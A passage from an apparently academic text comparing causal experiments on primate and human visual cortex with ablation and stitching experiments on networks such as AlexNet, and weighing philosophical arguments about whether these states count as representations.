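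*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* covers more sites, but with less control over the procedure. The researchers stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective, while patients looked at a real face. Patients reported distortion only at some of the face-selective sites, and never in sham trials with no current. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because their equipment and the clinical schedule did not allow a well-controlled experiment.

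In 2019 James Marshel and colleagues came closer to the precision of experiments on artificial networks. They trained mice to respond differently to stripes at two orientations, then used light to activate individually chosen neurons in the visual cortex. When they activated neurons that respond most strongly to one orientation, the mice behaved as if they had seen those stripes. The activity also spread to untargeted neurons that respond to similar orientations, and the resulting pattern resembled the one real stripes produce. This makes it less likely that the mice were reacting to an unnatural pattern of activity. However, recognising stripes is a much simpler task than recognising objects such as dogs.

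### Comparing the brain with a network

An experimenter who removes a unit from AlexNet has several advantages over one who silences part of IT:

| | Experiments on monkeys or patients | Experiments on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Units recorded** | typically a few hundred neurons or sites | all 650,000 |
| **Precision** | usually a cluster of neurons | any single unit or connection |
| **Same image again** | a slightly different response | an identical response |
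| **Number of trials** | hundreds in a session | as many as needed |
| **Compensation** | can begin within minutes | none without retraining |
| **Wiring** | partly known | completely known |
| **Subjects** | often two monkeys or one patient | any number of copies |

The biggest difference between causal tests in the cortex and in networks is precision. An injection in Rajalingham and DiCarlo's study silenced a region roughly 2.5 millimetres across. A sphere of that size has a volume of about 8 cubic millimetres and, if it were all cortex, would contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, the same order of magnitude as the number of units in AlexNet. Researchers can check where a drug has gone, as they did for *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* by mixing it with a substance that shows up on brain scans. But they can't use muscimol to silence only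 the neurons that respond to dogs if these are mixed in with neurons that respond to chairs.

This limits both the range and the accuracy of what we know. Stimulation works best where similar neurons are clustered together, which is why so much of the evidence concerns faces. A distinction that depends on neurons scattered across IT would be much harder to test, even if the monkey relied on it just as heavily. In a convolutional network, we can silence scattered units as easily as clustered ones.

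Even a well-placed current may affect the wrong neurons. Kumar and colleagues warn that it can excite axons that pass the electrode on their way between other areas. Stimulating one face patch also activates others. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom current at one site changed face-selective activity elsewhere, including in the opposite hemisphere. If researchers record only a small part of the brain, they may not know which of these changes affected the decision.

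Signals in the brain also travel in both directions between areas. In *The effects of prefrontal cortex inactivation on object responses of single neurons*, Monosov, Sheinberg and Thompson found that changing activity in part of the frontal lobe altered the responses of IT neurons during a search task. A monkey might therefore perform worse after a drug is injected into the frontal lobe because IT has changed, even though the drug never reached IT. In AlexNet, signals travel only forwards, so silencing a unit in the fifth layer can't change the fourth. We also know every weight, so we can trace the effect of a change through each later layer.

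Noise makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose silencing a site reduces accuracy from 84% to 82%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n trials is about

√(2 × 0.83 × 0.17 / n),

so n has to be about 2,800 for the 2-point drop to be twice its standard error. That means 5,600 trials in all. For comparison, *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* describes stimulation sessions of 210 trials each, with two monkeys judging how glossy an object looked. At that rate, a single comparison would take 27 sessions. A network gives the same label every time it processes an image, so any label that changes after an ablation changed because of it. We still need enough images to know whether the effect holds for others, but we don't need to show each one repeatedly.

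The brain can compensate for silenced neurons, which can completely hide the effect of silencing them. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, found that monkeys compensated for the loss of parietal activity at two timescales. In area MT, which processes motion, the effects of silencing neurons faded over tens of minutes. The effects also largely disappeared, even early on, when the moving picture stayed on the screen for more than 350 milliseconds. If silencing an area changes nothing, the brain may still normally use that area but have found another way to do the task. A trained network can have spare copies of the information, but it cannot reorganise itself during the test.

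Finally, samples are very small, because experiments on monkeys require surgery and long training and raise serious ethical objections, and in patients the doctors decide where the electrodes go. When the two monkeys in Kumar's study reacted in opposite ways, the researchers had to retrain one to find out that the position of the target mattered. With networks, they could have trained twenty copies with each arrangement and compared them.

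Some problems affect experiments on both brains and networks. A current can make neurons fire together in a way that no picture would, just as swapping activity between images can put a network into an unnatural state. Muscimol silences neurons, much like setting a network's units to zero, and researchers have no comparable drug for holding each neuron at its average activity. A failure to find an effect is also hard to interpret in either system. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in visual cortex, includes experiments in which the current failed to bias monkeys towards the stimuli that the neurons responded to most strongly. The monkeys may not have used those neurons, or the experimenters may have stimulated the neurons in the wrong way.

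### Are manipulable states real representations?

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that experiments like these should end the debate over whether brains contain representations. They think that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, rather than merely supposing that they exist, and that neural representations are therefore "as real as neurons".

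On their account, a signal is a sensory representation only if it carries information about something outside the system, it belongs to a range of similar signals that map onto a range of similar external states, and the system uses it to guide behaviour. One of their main examples is MT, where most neurons prefer a particular direction of motion and neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions. Stimulating a site in MT tends to make monkeys report motion in the direction that its neurons prefer. Silencing MT with a drug makes monkeys much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual tasks.

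The argument draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued in 1983 that we should believe electrons are real because physicists can use them to affect other things. Experimenters had, for example, sprayed electrons onto a niobium ball to change its charge. Hacking considered this a better reason to believe in electrons than any theory about them.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that the comparison fails. An experimenter who stimulates MT manipulates neurons, and instruments can detect the change in their firing. But a representation also has content, and no instrument detects that the firing is about leftward motion. That claim requires a theory of content, and Thomson and Piccinini supply one in which content depends partly on the system's function. Someone who rejects representations could therefore accept every result from MT and say only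 that the neurons affect behaviour.

Drayson also discusses Bence Nanay's argument that representations are real, which draws on experiments on reaching and grasping. In those experiments, researchers change the size or position of an object and see how a person's hand responds. Drayson objects that the researchers manipulate the object and only infer that a representation changed. The MT experiments are better in this respect because they change the neurons directly. She doesn't deny that representations exist, but claims that the experiments support them as evidence normally supports a scientific theory, without settling the question independently of theory.

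Being able to manipulate a state does not seem to be enough to make it a representation of whatever it affects. If it were, units that detect a single altered pixel would represent dogs whenever a network relied on that pixel to label dogs.

However, the experiments show more than that stimulating neurons changes a monkey's choices. In MT, the monkey's answer moved in the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred, and in the 2006 face experiment the shift was larger where the neurons were more selective. Drayson mentions Rosa Cao's proposal that a neural state can serve as a representation to the extent that changes in it match the changes in content that behaviour reflects. By this standard, the parietal site that always produced "concave" would do badly, and the face-selective sites would do fairly well.

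Ramsey could still describe the face neurons as a relay between the eye and the monkey's response, like the frog's fly-detecting cells. One way to test this is to change which eye movement reports which category. Stimulating the neurons should keep producing the same movement if they simply trigger it, but the movement should change with the new rule if they contribute information about the category. Kumar's target swap comes close to such a test, but the result was mixed, since the current sometimes biased choices towards a side and sometimes towards a category. Even a clear result would not completely satisfy Ramsey, because retraining could have connected the same relay to a different movement.

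Manipulation has established even less about structure. Thomson and Piccinini point out that animals that have learned to use a sensory implant become disoriented if experimenters scramble the mapping between the sensor and the brain. So the mapping matters, but scrambling it also changes which signal goes with which place, whereas Artiga's test requires changing the relations among the vehicles while each vehicle keeps its own target. Marco Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that nobody has observed a structural representation in neural activity at any scale.

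Experiments that remove tissue can also mislead us about what an area does. In a note to *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini mention that destroying motor cortex sometimes causes no notable problem with movement but makes new movements harder to learn. If researchers had tested only movements the animal already knew, they might have concluded that the area did nothing.

### Does the network's advantage extend to content?

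The practical advantages of networks mostly help with questions about use, but they also help with questions about content, meaning what a site or unit represents. Suppose we want to know whether a face-selective site represents faces or round things with a certain arrangement of parts. We could repeat the 2006 experiment with masks, apples and cartoon houses, but each new decision would require more training, and training may change how the monkey's brain uses the site. In AlexNet, we can silence a unit and measure the effect on all 1,000 categories, then test it on drawings that separate roundness from other features. The network stays the same throughout, so we can rule out wrong descriptions of the unit much faster.

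We also know far more about how a network acquired its abilities than about how an animal did. This matters if content depends on function and function depends on learning, as Dretske holds. AlexNet's training photographs still exist, so we can check whether the dogs in them usually stood on grass, and train a new copy on photographs where they don't. Nobody has a comparable record of what a macaque has seen, let alone of how its visual system evolved. But this record helps us work out what a network represents only if a theory like Dretske's is correct, which no experiment on AlexNet can establish.

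People can tell us what they experience, but when Schalk's patient reports seeing a face, that report depends on processing in the whole brain. So the stimulated neurons might represent a face, or only an arrangement of features that later areas treat as a sign of one.

The illusory faces are also relevant to the question of error. They can't be explained as correct detection of something added to the scene, because the current added nothing to it. The same would be true of a network's response if we forced its bed units on and left the photograph alone. But when bed units responded to the altered ski-resort photograph, one could argue that they had correctly detected the added pixels.

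But producing a false signal in this way does not prove that the state already had content. If we push the needle of a fuel gauge to "full" when the tank is empty, the gauge gives a false reading because it already had the function of showing how much fuel was left. A twig pushed the same distance has no such function, so nothing about it is false, even if it falls on a switch and starts a pump.

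## Experiments that join a network and a brain

An electrical current or a drug usually affects a whole cluster of neurons. A picture can be more selective, because neighbouring neurons respond to somewhat different patterns. If a network predicts those responses well enough, researchers can use it to design a picture that excites one recording site but not the others. This is a harder test than the usual similarity scores, because the researchers choose the target response before the monkey sees the picture. Other experiments instead feed recorded brain activity into a network.

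### Designing pictures to control neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tried to control neurons in macaque V4. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later analysis of the same recordings, three monkeys viewed 640 grey pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers used AlexNet's activity to build an encoding model of each recording site. They then adjusted the pixels of new images, as in feature visualisation, until the model predicted the response they wanted. Depending on the image, this was either the strongest possible response at one site or a response at one site while the rest stayed quiet.

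When the monkeys saw these images, the targeted sites fired beyond the levels that naturalistic pictures had produced. Control over whole groups of sites was imperfect, but Bashivan and colleagues describe it as better than anyone had managed before. The images were patterns quite unlike the pictures used to fit the encoding models, so the models had captured more than the quirks of one image set.

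Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, took the method to IT and made the changes much subtler. On the first day, they recorded from about ten sites while a monkey viewed photographs. Overnight, they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to alter new photographs slightly. On the second day, they showed the monkey both the original and the altered versions. These are the results for three sites, in spikes per second:

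| Target site | Range for 50 original photographs | Average for altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

To measure precision, they split the change in the sites' activity, c, into a part along the intended direction and a part at right angles to it:

intended effect = c · u

side effect = c − (c · u)u

Here u is a direction of length one. If the goal is to raise only the first of three sites, u is (1, 0, 0). A change of (3, 0.4, −0.3) then has an intended effect of 3 and a side effect of length 0.5. In four experiments with more complicated goals, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the side effect after corrections for noise and the number of sites. The network predicted which goals would be easier to reach, but the effects it predicted were generally larger than those measured in the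 monkeys.

The alterations were almost invisible. If a site that normally responds to faces can fire at its maximum for a photograph that still looks like a teapot, its firing does not guarantee that anyone sees a face. But the monkeys only had to look at the pictures, so we don't know whether they noticed a difference, or whether the extra activity served as a sign of anything in later brain areas.

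### Breeding pictures from a neuron's responses

An encoding model can find only the patterns it has learned to predict. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided this limit by using a network only to draw the pictures and letting the recorded responses decide which to keep. Their image generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. The loop has four steps:

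1. The generator draws pictures from 40 codes, which at the start produce random grey textures.
2. The monkey sees each picture for a tenth of a second, and the researchers count the neuron's spikes.
3. The program keeps the ten codes that produced the strongest responses. It makes 30 new codes by mixing pairs of old ones, favouring the more successful, and randomly changing about a quarter of the numbers.
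4. The generator draws the next 40 pictures, and the process repeats for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

The researchers first tested the method on cases where they could check the results. In a variant of AlexNet, most of the evolved pictures activated their target unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. The pictures evolved for neurons in monkey V1 contained mostly lines at the angles already known to activate those neurons most strongly.

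They then ran 46 experiments in the IT of six monkeys. Responses to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45 of them, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of ordinary pictures stayed level or fell slightly. In 25 experiments, the strongest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from the strongest response to an ordinary one, and the evolved picture drew the stronger response in 24 of these.

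The pictures evolved for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most to the heads and bodies of monkeys. The best evolved pictures excited it more than any of those monkeys did, although they were not clearly pictures of monkeys. A researcher with only the natural images might well have called the neuron a monkey detector. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such neurons carry information about objects without depicting them faithfully.

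A neuron need not represent what is in the picture that excites it most. If content depends on function, as Shea holds, the neuron could still represent monkeys, because a macaque ordinarily sees many monkeys and no evolved pictures. But the experiment weakens the case for inferring what a neuron represents from the photographs that excite it most. The result also depends on the generator, which can produce some images more easily than others. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* therefore ran two searches at once for the same neuron, each with a different generator.

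Ponce and colleagues also tested encoding models against the evolved pictures. They fitted models based on AlexNet to the responses of two IT sites to natural images, then used the models to design pictures that should excite those sites strongly. The models predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but they predicted too little activity for the evolved pictures and too much for the designed ones. The designed pictures excited the sites significantly less than the evolved pictures did. A model based on a network can therefore predict IT responses to photographs reasonably well, yet underestimate or overestimate responses to pictures that don't look like photographs.

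Designed pictures can also help show which features do not affect a response. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used models of mouse V1 to find varied images that should excite a neuron about as much as its best image. Control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, produced only 55% as much activity as the varied ones. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to human fMRI in *From Activation to Specificity*. Their automated system generates images to test whether a brain region responds to a concept itself or to something that usually accompanies it.

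### Feeding brain activity into a network

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, reasoned that if a network layer corresponds to a brain region, the region's activity should be able to replace the layer's. They fitted a linear translation from brain activity to the activity of one layer of VGG-16. For images not used in the fitting, they inserted the translated brain activity at that layer, without giving the network the image, and ran the remaining layers to produce an output. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes a similar test for comparing two networks, called model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained translation.

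The two-unit layer from the discussion of encoding models shows how this differs from measuring shared activity. Unit 1 varies with brightness (0 or 10), and unit 2 with whether the image shows an animal (0 or 1). Suppose the next layer labels an image "animal" if unit 2 exceeds 0.5. A translation that reproduces unit 1 perfectly but always sets unit 2 to its average of 0.5 captures 99% of the layer's variance, yet the network labels every image an artefact. If the translation reproduces only unit 2, it captures 1% of the variance, but the network labels every image correctly. The later layers' weights are fixed, so the label depends only on the information those layers already use.

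Sexton and Love applied the method to two sets of human fMRI data and to recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques. In the human data, the network performed above chance with activity from each visual region they tested, including V1. This is a modest standard, because their score measures whether pictures of a category tend to get a higher probability for that category than other pictures do. A network can score above chance without ever ranking the correct label first.

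Earlier studies had found that early brain areas match early layers and later areas match later ones. Sexton and Love found the same pattern in the monkey data when they used an ordinary encoding model. But when they inserted the brain activity into the network, activity from every region worked best in the later layers. They infer that even early visual areas carry information about object category, although most of the activity in those areas reflects simpler features.

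Sexton and Love propose that IT sends this information back to V1 and V4. In the monkey recordings, they used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future. V4 predicted IT first when they compared spike counts, but IT predicted V4 first when they compared how well each area's activity drove the network. This fits their proposal, but they did not manipulate the monkeys' brain activity, and a third area that influenced both could produce the same pattern. Silencing IT while recording from V4 would be a better test.

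A less interesting explanation for the late layers' advantage is that an early layer needs fine detail about edges and positions, which fMRI may not supply, while a late layer can give roughly the right answer from coarser information. Sexton and Love answer this with two controls. When they replaced brain activity with the images' own pixels, the earliest layers worked best, so the method has no built-in bias towards late layers. When they added random noise to a layer, later layers tended to remove it. These controls help, but pixels lack the noise of a brain scan, and errors in translating brain activity into layer activity may not behave like random noise.

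The layer-by-layer match is stronger in some networks than in others. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, compared 29 networks with human visual cortex and found that networks that recognised images better tended to match the order of its areas less well.

Sexton and Love's method tests only whether the network can use information in brain activity. If V1 activity helps VGG-16 to recognise a ship, the network's later layers can use something in that activity, but the person's brain may not. For example, activity from the fusiform face area, when used in the late layers, supported recognition of photographs without faces about as well as activity from a region associated with object shape. That result doesn't show that the face area helps people recognise ships.

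### Representation with a capital "R"

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle base their terminology on this distinction in *Representation with a capital 'R'*. They use "representation" with a small "r" for any encoding of information, and reserve the capital for information that the system itself uses. Like Pohl and colleagues, they argue that researchers must disturb the system to show that it uses the information.

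To show why it matters, they built two encoding models of one person's fusiform face area. Both predicted the area's average response from the same layer of AlexNet, the first fully connected one, and both used 1,000 training images. One was an ordinary ridge regression. The other was a lasso regression, which allowed no negative weights and replaced the penalty λ Σⱼ wⱼ² with

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

Cutting a weight from 0.1 to 0 reduces the lasso sum by 0.1 but the ridge sum by only 0.01. Lasso therefore sets many weights to exactly zero and relies on fewer units. Prince and colleagues ruled out negative weights because AlexNet's units pass on only positive signals, so a unit should contribute by being active rather than inactive.

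The lasso and ridge models predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each model, the researchers then silenced the 41 AlexNet units with the largest weights, 1% of the layer, and measured the loss of accuracy in each of the 1,000 categories. The two sets of losses correlated at only 0.149. Several of the categories most affected by silencing the lasso units, such as "trombone" and "balance beam", had photographs containing faces. Silencing the ridge units instead harmed categories such as "container ship" and "pole".

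So two encoding models with nearly the same score can point to units that have different functions in the network. The size of the difference is harder to judge, because Prince and colleagues studied one region in one person, and noise in the losses for single categories would lower the correlation even if the two sets of units had similar functions. Ridge regression also spreads its weights over many units, so its top 41 may be a poor sample of those the model relies on.

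More importantly, the experiment disturbs only AlexNet. It shows that the two models imply different things about what the face area does, but not which model is right. The faces in the trombone photographs favour the lasso model, because independent evidence shows that damage to the face area impairs face perception. A proper test would compare the network's losses with the effects of disrupting the same person's brain.

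### From neurons to behaviour

In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari assess the work of Bashivan and of Sexton and Love as attempts to explain how the brain recognises objects. They think both improve on similarity measures, which may compare features that have nothing to do with recognition. Bashivan's images show that a network can be used to control neurons' activity as well as predict it. Sexton and Love connect brain activity to a task.

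Each experiment leaves out something the other includes. Bashivan and colleagues tested how pictures affect activity in V4, but not how that activity affects anything the monkey does. They also drove the neurons beyond their usual range, which Grujičić and Illari say might satisfy an engineer but not a physiologist. Sexton and Love did link brain activity to behaviour, but the behaviour was only a label from VGG-16, and the whole result depended on how they translated brain activity into network activity.

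Grujičić and Illari also argue that the results conflict. Bashivan and colleagues controlled V4 using the part of the network they took to correspond to V4, whereas Sexton and Love found that V4 works best in the late layers. Grujičić and Illari hold that an explanation must specify which part of a system performs which operation, so they conclude from the two incompatible answers that the explanation is still missing. They recommend building networks with an explicit hypothesis about which layer corresponds to which area.

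The conflict may be smaller than they suggest. Most of V4's activity could resemble that of a middle layer, while the small part related to categories is easiest for a late layer to use. Both findings would then be correct, but neither would show what V4 contributes when a monkey recognises a dog.

Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, came closer to answering that kind of question for IT. They trained networks whose units lie on a flat sheet, with a penalty that encouraged nearby units to respond alike, as nearby neurons often do. They then used a monkey's responses to 4,000 images to find the place on the sheet that best matched the monkey's implanted electrodes, so that each electrode had a counterpart in the network.

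They then simulated an electric current at each candidate electrode. The added activity fades with distance d from the electrode in proportion to e^(−d/λ), where λ is larger for stronger currents. The task used sequences of seven pictures that changed gradually from one image to another, and the monkey had to choose which end of the sequence a picture resembled more. The researchers selected the electrodes and sequences for which the network predicted the largest change in the monkey's choices, and tested them in two macaques.

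The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.53, although the network tended to overestimate the effect. In a second experiment, stimulation shifted one monkey's choices significantly in the intended direction (p = 0.043). The researchers could not repeat this in the other monkey because its recordings had deteriorated.

Mehrer and colleagues came much closer to the test needed for Prince's two encoding models, because they disturbed matching places in a network and a brain and compared the effects on choices. But the network's choices came from a rule that the researchers supplied. They compared its activity for each picture with its activity for the two alternatives, and counted the more similar alternative as its answer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the monkey uses the stimulated activity, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses the corresponding activity.

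## Arguments over whether the structure is representation

People who disagree about whether networks and brains contain representations often accept the same experimental results. They disagree about what else a state needs in order to represent something, and whether anyone has found it.

### Poldrack's case

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that activity in both convolutional networks and visual cortex meets Ramsey's job description. On his account, we can recognise a cat because the visual system analyses the image in stages, from edges to more complex features. This works because the visible world also consists of parts within parts. He argues that the states involved have four properties:

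1. **Causal dependence.** A feature of the scene reliably triggers the state.
2. **Structural match.** The hierarchy of states reflects the structure of the visual world.
3. **Activity without the usual stimulus.** The state can do its job when the thing it stands for is absent.
4. **Error.** The state can occur in response to the wrong thing.

The evidence for causal dependence is good, but Poldrack agrees that it isn't enough, since pancreatic cells respond reliably to blood sugar.

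His argument for a structural match draws on work by the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark and the mathematician David Rolnick. They point out that physical interactions are mostly local and that large things are made of smaller ones. A convolutional network's small filters suit the first property and its stacked layers suit the second, so the network has useful assumptions built in before training. However, an untrained network has the same filters and layers but can't tell dogs from other objects, so a match between the architecture and the world can't be what makes a particular state about dogs.

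Poldrack also argues that training teaches the network which small part of the space of possible images contains natural photographs. This structure is a better candidate for representation because the network learns it, but it might reflect textures or backgrounds as much as objects. He writes that a network's geometry explained nearly all the explainable variance in monkey responses. Other results are less favourable. In the comparison of nine networks, for example, the average for human IT was 48%, even after fitting.

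Anderson and Champion (2021), in *Some dilemmas for an account of neural representation*, accept Poldrack's description of how neuroscientists use the word "representation", but not his defence of that use. *Locating representations in the brain*, the introduction to a journal collection on the subject, summarises their dilemma. If neural representations must physically mirror the world, as the map of the body on the cortex does, then networks don't have them, because networks match the world only mathematically. If a mathematical match is enough, neural representations no longer do what something must do to count as a representation.

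Poldrack could accept that a physical match is unnecessary. He mentions place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a certain location. Most neuroscientists say that these cells represent places, even though neighbouring cells need not correspond to neighbouring locations. The other half of the dilemma is harder to avoid, because mathematical correspondences are so easy to find that even three pebbles can "map" three cities.

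As examples of activity without the usual stimulus, Poldrack cites the mice that behaved as if they saw stripes when light activated their neurons, and the patient who saw illusory faces. He counts activity that an experimenter causes, as well as activity that arises within the brain. AlexNet meets that standard, since we can force its units on, but so do the pancreatic cells, since some diabetes drugs make them release insulin even when blood sugar is low. To separate representations from mere responses, the condition probably has to require that the system can produce the state by itself, which people can do when they imagine a face but AlexNet can't.

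### The panda and the gibbon

Poldrack's example of error is a photograph of a panda, altered too slightly for a person to notice, which a network labels "gibbon". This is misrepresentation only if the network's state is about gibbons. The state may instead be about "gibbons or pandas altered in this way", in which case it was correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described this general difficulty, which is known as the disjunction problem.

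Poldrack replies that we know the network's function exactly, because engineers trained it to minimise errors in classifying pictures of objects. By that standard, calling a panda a gibbon is an error. The reply is attractive because we can't look up a brain area's function in this way. But training minimises only the error on the training photographs. The altered panda isn't one of them, so the training error is the same whether the network has learned "gibbon" or "gibbon or altered panda". To count "gibbon" as an error, we have to describe the goal more generally, as naming the object in any photograph. The engineers surely wanted that, but the training error doesn't measure it.

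The standard of correctness in training also comes from whoever supplies the labels. Cichy and colleagues trained one network on randomly assigned labels. If a photograph of a dog had the label "teapot", the training objective would count "dog" as the mistake. The network's output can be wrong in the way a fuel gauge can, relative to a purpose people gave it. This may be enough for representation, but a brain's standard of correctness would have to come from somewhere else, such as evolution or the animal's own learning.

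Even with a generous description of the goal, the training objective applies directly only to the network's output. Suppose a unit in a middle layer responds to floppy ears, including those of a lop-eared rabbit that the network mislabels as a spaniel. Backpropagation calculates that less activity from the unit would reduce the error, although the ears really are floppy. This calculation measures the unit's effect on the answer, not whether the unit was right about the ears. Poldrack's argument therefore supports the claim that the network's labels can be wrong, but gives much less support to the same claim about the middle layers, where most of the resemblance to cortex lies.

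### Too many possible images

Poldrack also argues that no system could act intelligently without representations. He illustrates this with a greyscale photograph of his cat wearing a hat. It has 1,542,984 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness, so the number of possible images of that size is

256^1,542,984,

which has about 3.7 million digits. No animal or machine could learn the right response to each one separately. Computer scientists call this the curse of dimensionality. The only way round it is to treat many images alike, and that works only if the system groups them in a way that suits the world. Poldrack concludes that any intelligent system must contain states that are systematically related to the world's structure.

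The system has to generalise, but it can do so without any intermediate states. For example, a rule could compute one weighted sum of the pixels and answer "cat" if the total is above a threshold. This rule needs only 1,542,985 numbers, one weight per pixel and a threshold, and it gives an answer for every possible image. It would be very bad at recognising cats, so Poldrack could reply that intelligent behaviour requires something more complicated. But his conclusion would then depend on how hard it is to recognise cats, not just on the number of possible images.

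A more complicated system will have intermediate states that are presumably related to the world in some systematic way. Ramsey could accept this and still call them relays. The frog's fly-detecting cells also cope with an enormous number of patterns on the retina. Poldrack extends his argument to the fruit fly, which has about 5,600 photoreceptors. In his conclusion he uses "representation" for activity that is systematically related to the world's structure and plays a causal role in behaviour. If that is all the word means, he is probably right that intelligent systems need representations. But this definition seems to include the frog's cells and comes close to including the pancreatic cells that he wanted to exclude.

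### Content as a position among other patterns

The idea that geometry could determine what a state is about predates RSA. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, traces it to debates about the small neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that an activation pattern's content depends on its position relative to other patterns. A pattern would be about dogs because it lies near the pattern for wolves and far from the pattern for teapots.

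Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in two networks are hard to compare. Each unit supplies one dimension of the space, so networks with different numbers of units have different spaces. If content were a position in such a space, two people with different numbers of neurons could never have the same thought about dogs. They also argued that if the content of every pattern depends on its relations to all the others, we can compare two networks only as wholes, and learning about one new animal would slightly change the content of everything else.

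Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the objection about dimensions with an experiment. They trained small networks to classify colours, varying how the colours were encoded and how many units the middle layer had. They then compared the networks by correlating the distances between activation patterns, a method that is essentially RSA and works regardless of the number of units. The correlations were high even between networks with different designs. Kieval notes that the paper introducing RSA to neuroscience cites their work.

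Their method shows that different networks can share a geometry, but not what connects that geometry to the world. In the four-image example, we can swap the cat with the car and the dog with the chair without changing any distance between the patterns, so we can't tell from the distances alone which pattern is about the cat. We know only because we know which photograph produced it. A larger set of images would probably be less symmetrical, but something other than the distances would still have to connect the patterns with animals and cars.

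Kieval describes another proposal, which he attributes to Nicholas Shea among others, that the vehicles of content are clusters of patterns. All the patterns in a cluster count as the same representation, and clusters in two networks can represent the same property if the same examples produce them. This avoids the worry that only whole networks can be compared, because adding a cluster for boats need not change what the dog cluster represents. It also suggests how a network could misrepresent an altered image of a panda, by producing a pattern that falls in the gibbon cluster.

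The networks that relied on one altered pixel are a problem for this proposal. They sorted their training photographs into the same categories as an ordinary network, so the same examples should produce corresponding clusters in both, even though the ordinary network had learned something about objects and the others had learned to find a pixel. To tell the clusters apart, we have to test the networks on photographs in which the pixel indicates a different category from the object shown.

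### More modest claims for RSA

Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging: proxy vehicles and provisional representations*, is more cautious. She calls an fMRI pattern a proxy vehicle because later brain areas receive spikes, not measurements of blood oxygen. She calls it a provisional representation because RSA can show that it has a suitable structure, but not that the brain uses it. She thinks RSA can bring us closer to understanding neural representation if researchers combine it with other methods.

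With AlexNet, we don't need a proxy, because an activation pattern is exactly what the next layer receives. But we can still only provisionally call the pattern a representation, because even a perfect recording of every unit doesn't show whether later layers use the structure that RSA finds.

Kieval suggests that RSA can be useful even if we can't settle what the patterns are about. He thinks it tests whether a network and a brain region share a "causal pattern", a regularity that we can reliably identify and use to make predictions without following every detail. He compares this to watching two chess programs play. In principle we could predict what the screen will show from its pixels and the programs' code, but it is much easier to think about knights and pawns. Clusters of activity might likewise make it easier to predict what a network or a brain will do. If both have the same causal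 pattern, we can experiment on the network and apply the results to the brain.

One difficulty is that the clusters depend partly on choices about the data. Kieval points out that in the 2008 study of human IT, the division between faces and bodies almost disappears when the analysis includes 10,000 voxels. He considers such choices legitimate if there are good theoretical or empirical reasons for them.

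A bigger difficulty is that networks with the same geometry can respond differently to the same kind of experiment, as the original and rotated versions of the two-unit layer did when their units were silenced. So a match in RSA doesn't by itself justify applying a network's ablation results to a brain. Mehrer and colleagues did predict some effects of stimulating a monkey's IT, but they first matched positions in their network with individual electrodes.

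Kieval's example, a study by Chris Martin and colleagues (2018), makes better use of RSA. Hairdryers look like guns but are conceptually more similar to hairbrushes. The researchers made one dissimilarity matrix from people's judgements of how objects look and another from what people know about them. The two matrices were not significantly correlated, yet activity in the perirhinal cortex, a region of the temporal lobe, reflected both. Unlike comparing a brain with a network, comparing a brain with descriptions of objects tests the structure item on the checklist.

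### Why decodable information need not be represented

Many neuroscientists infer that a brain area represents something because a classifier can read it from the area's activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
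2. If activity represents something, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the system can use.
4. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum, is similar enough to the way neurons read each other's signals.
5. So if a linear classifier succeeds, the activity probably represents the information.

They reject the fourth step. Neurons may be able to compute a weighted sum, but the classifier can find any weighted sum that works, including one that no neuron uses.

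Their main example is V1, where fMRI can reveal which way a set of stripes tilts. This is surprising, because the columns of neurons that prefer each angle are no wider than a voxel. One possible explanation is that each voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons that prefer one angle. Suppose its average response to left-tilted and right-tilted stripes differs by only a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. One voxel would then identify the tilt 52% of the time. If the noise is independent, 400 such voxels together have a d′ of

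0.1 × √400 = 2,

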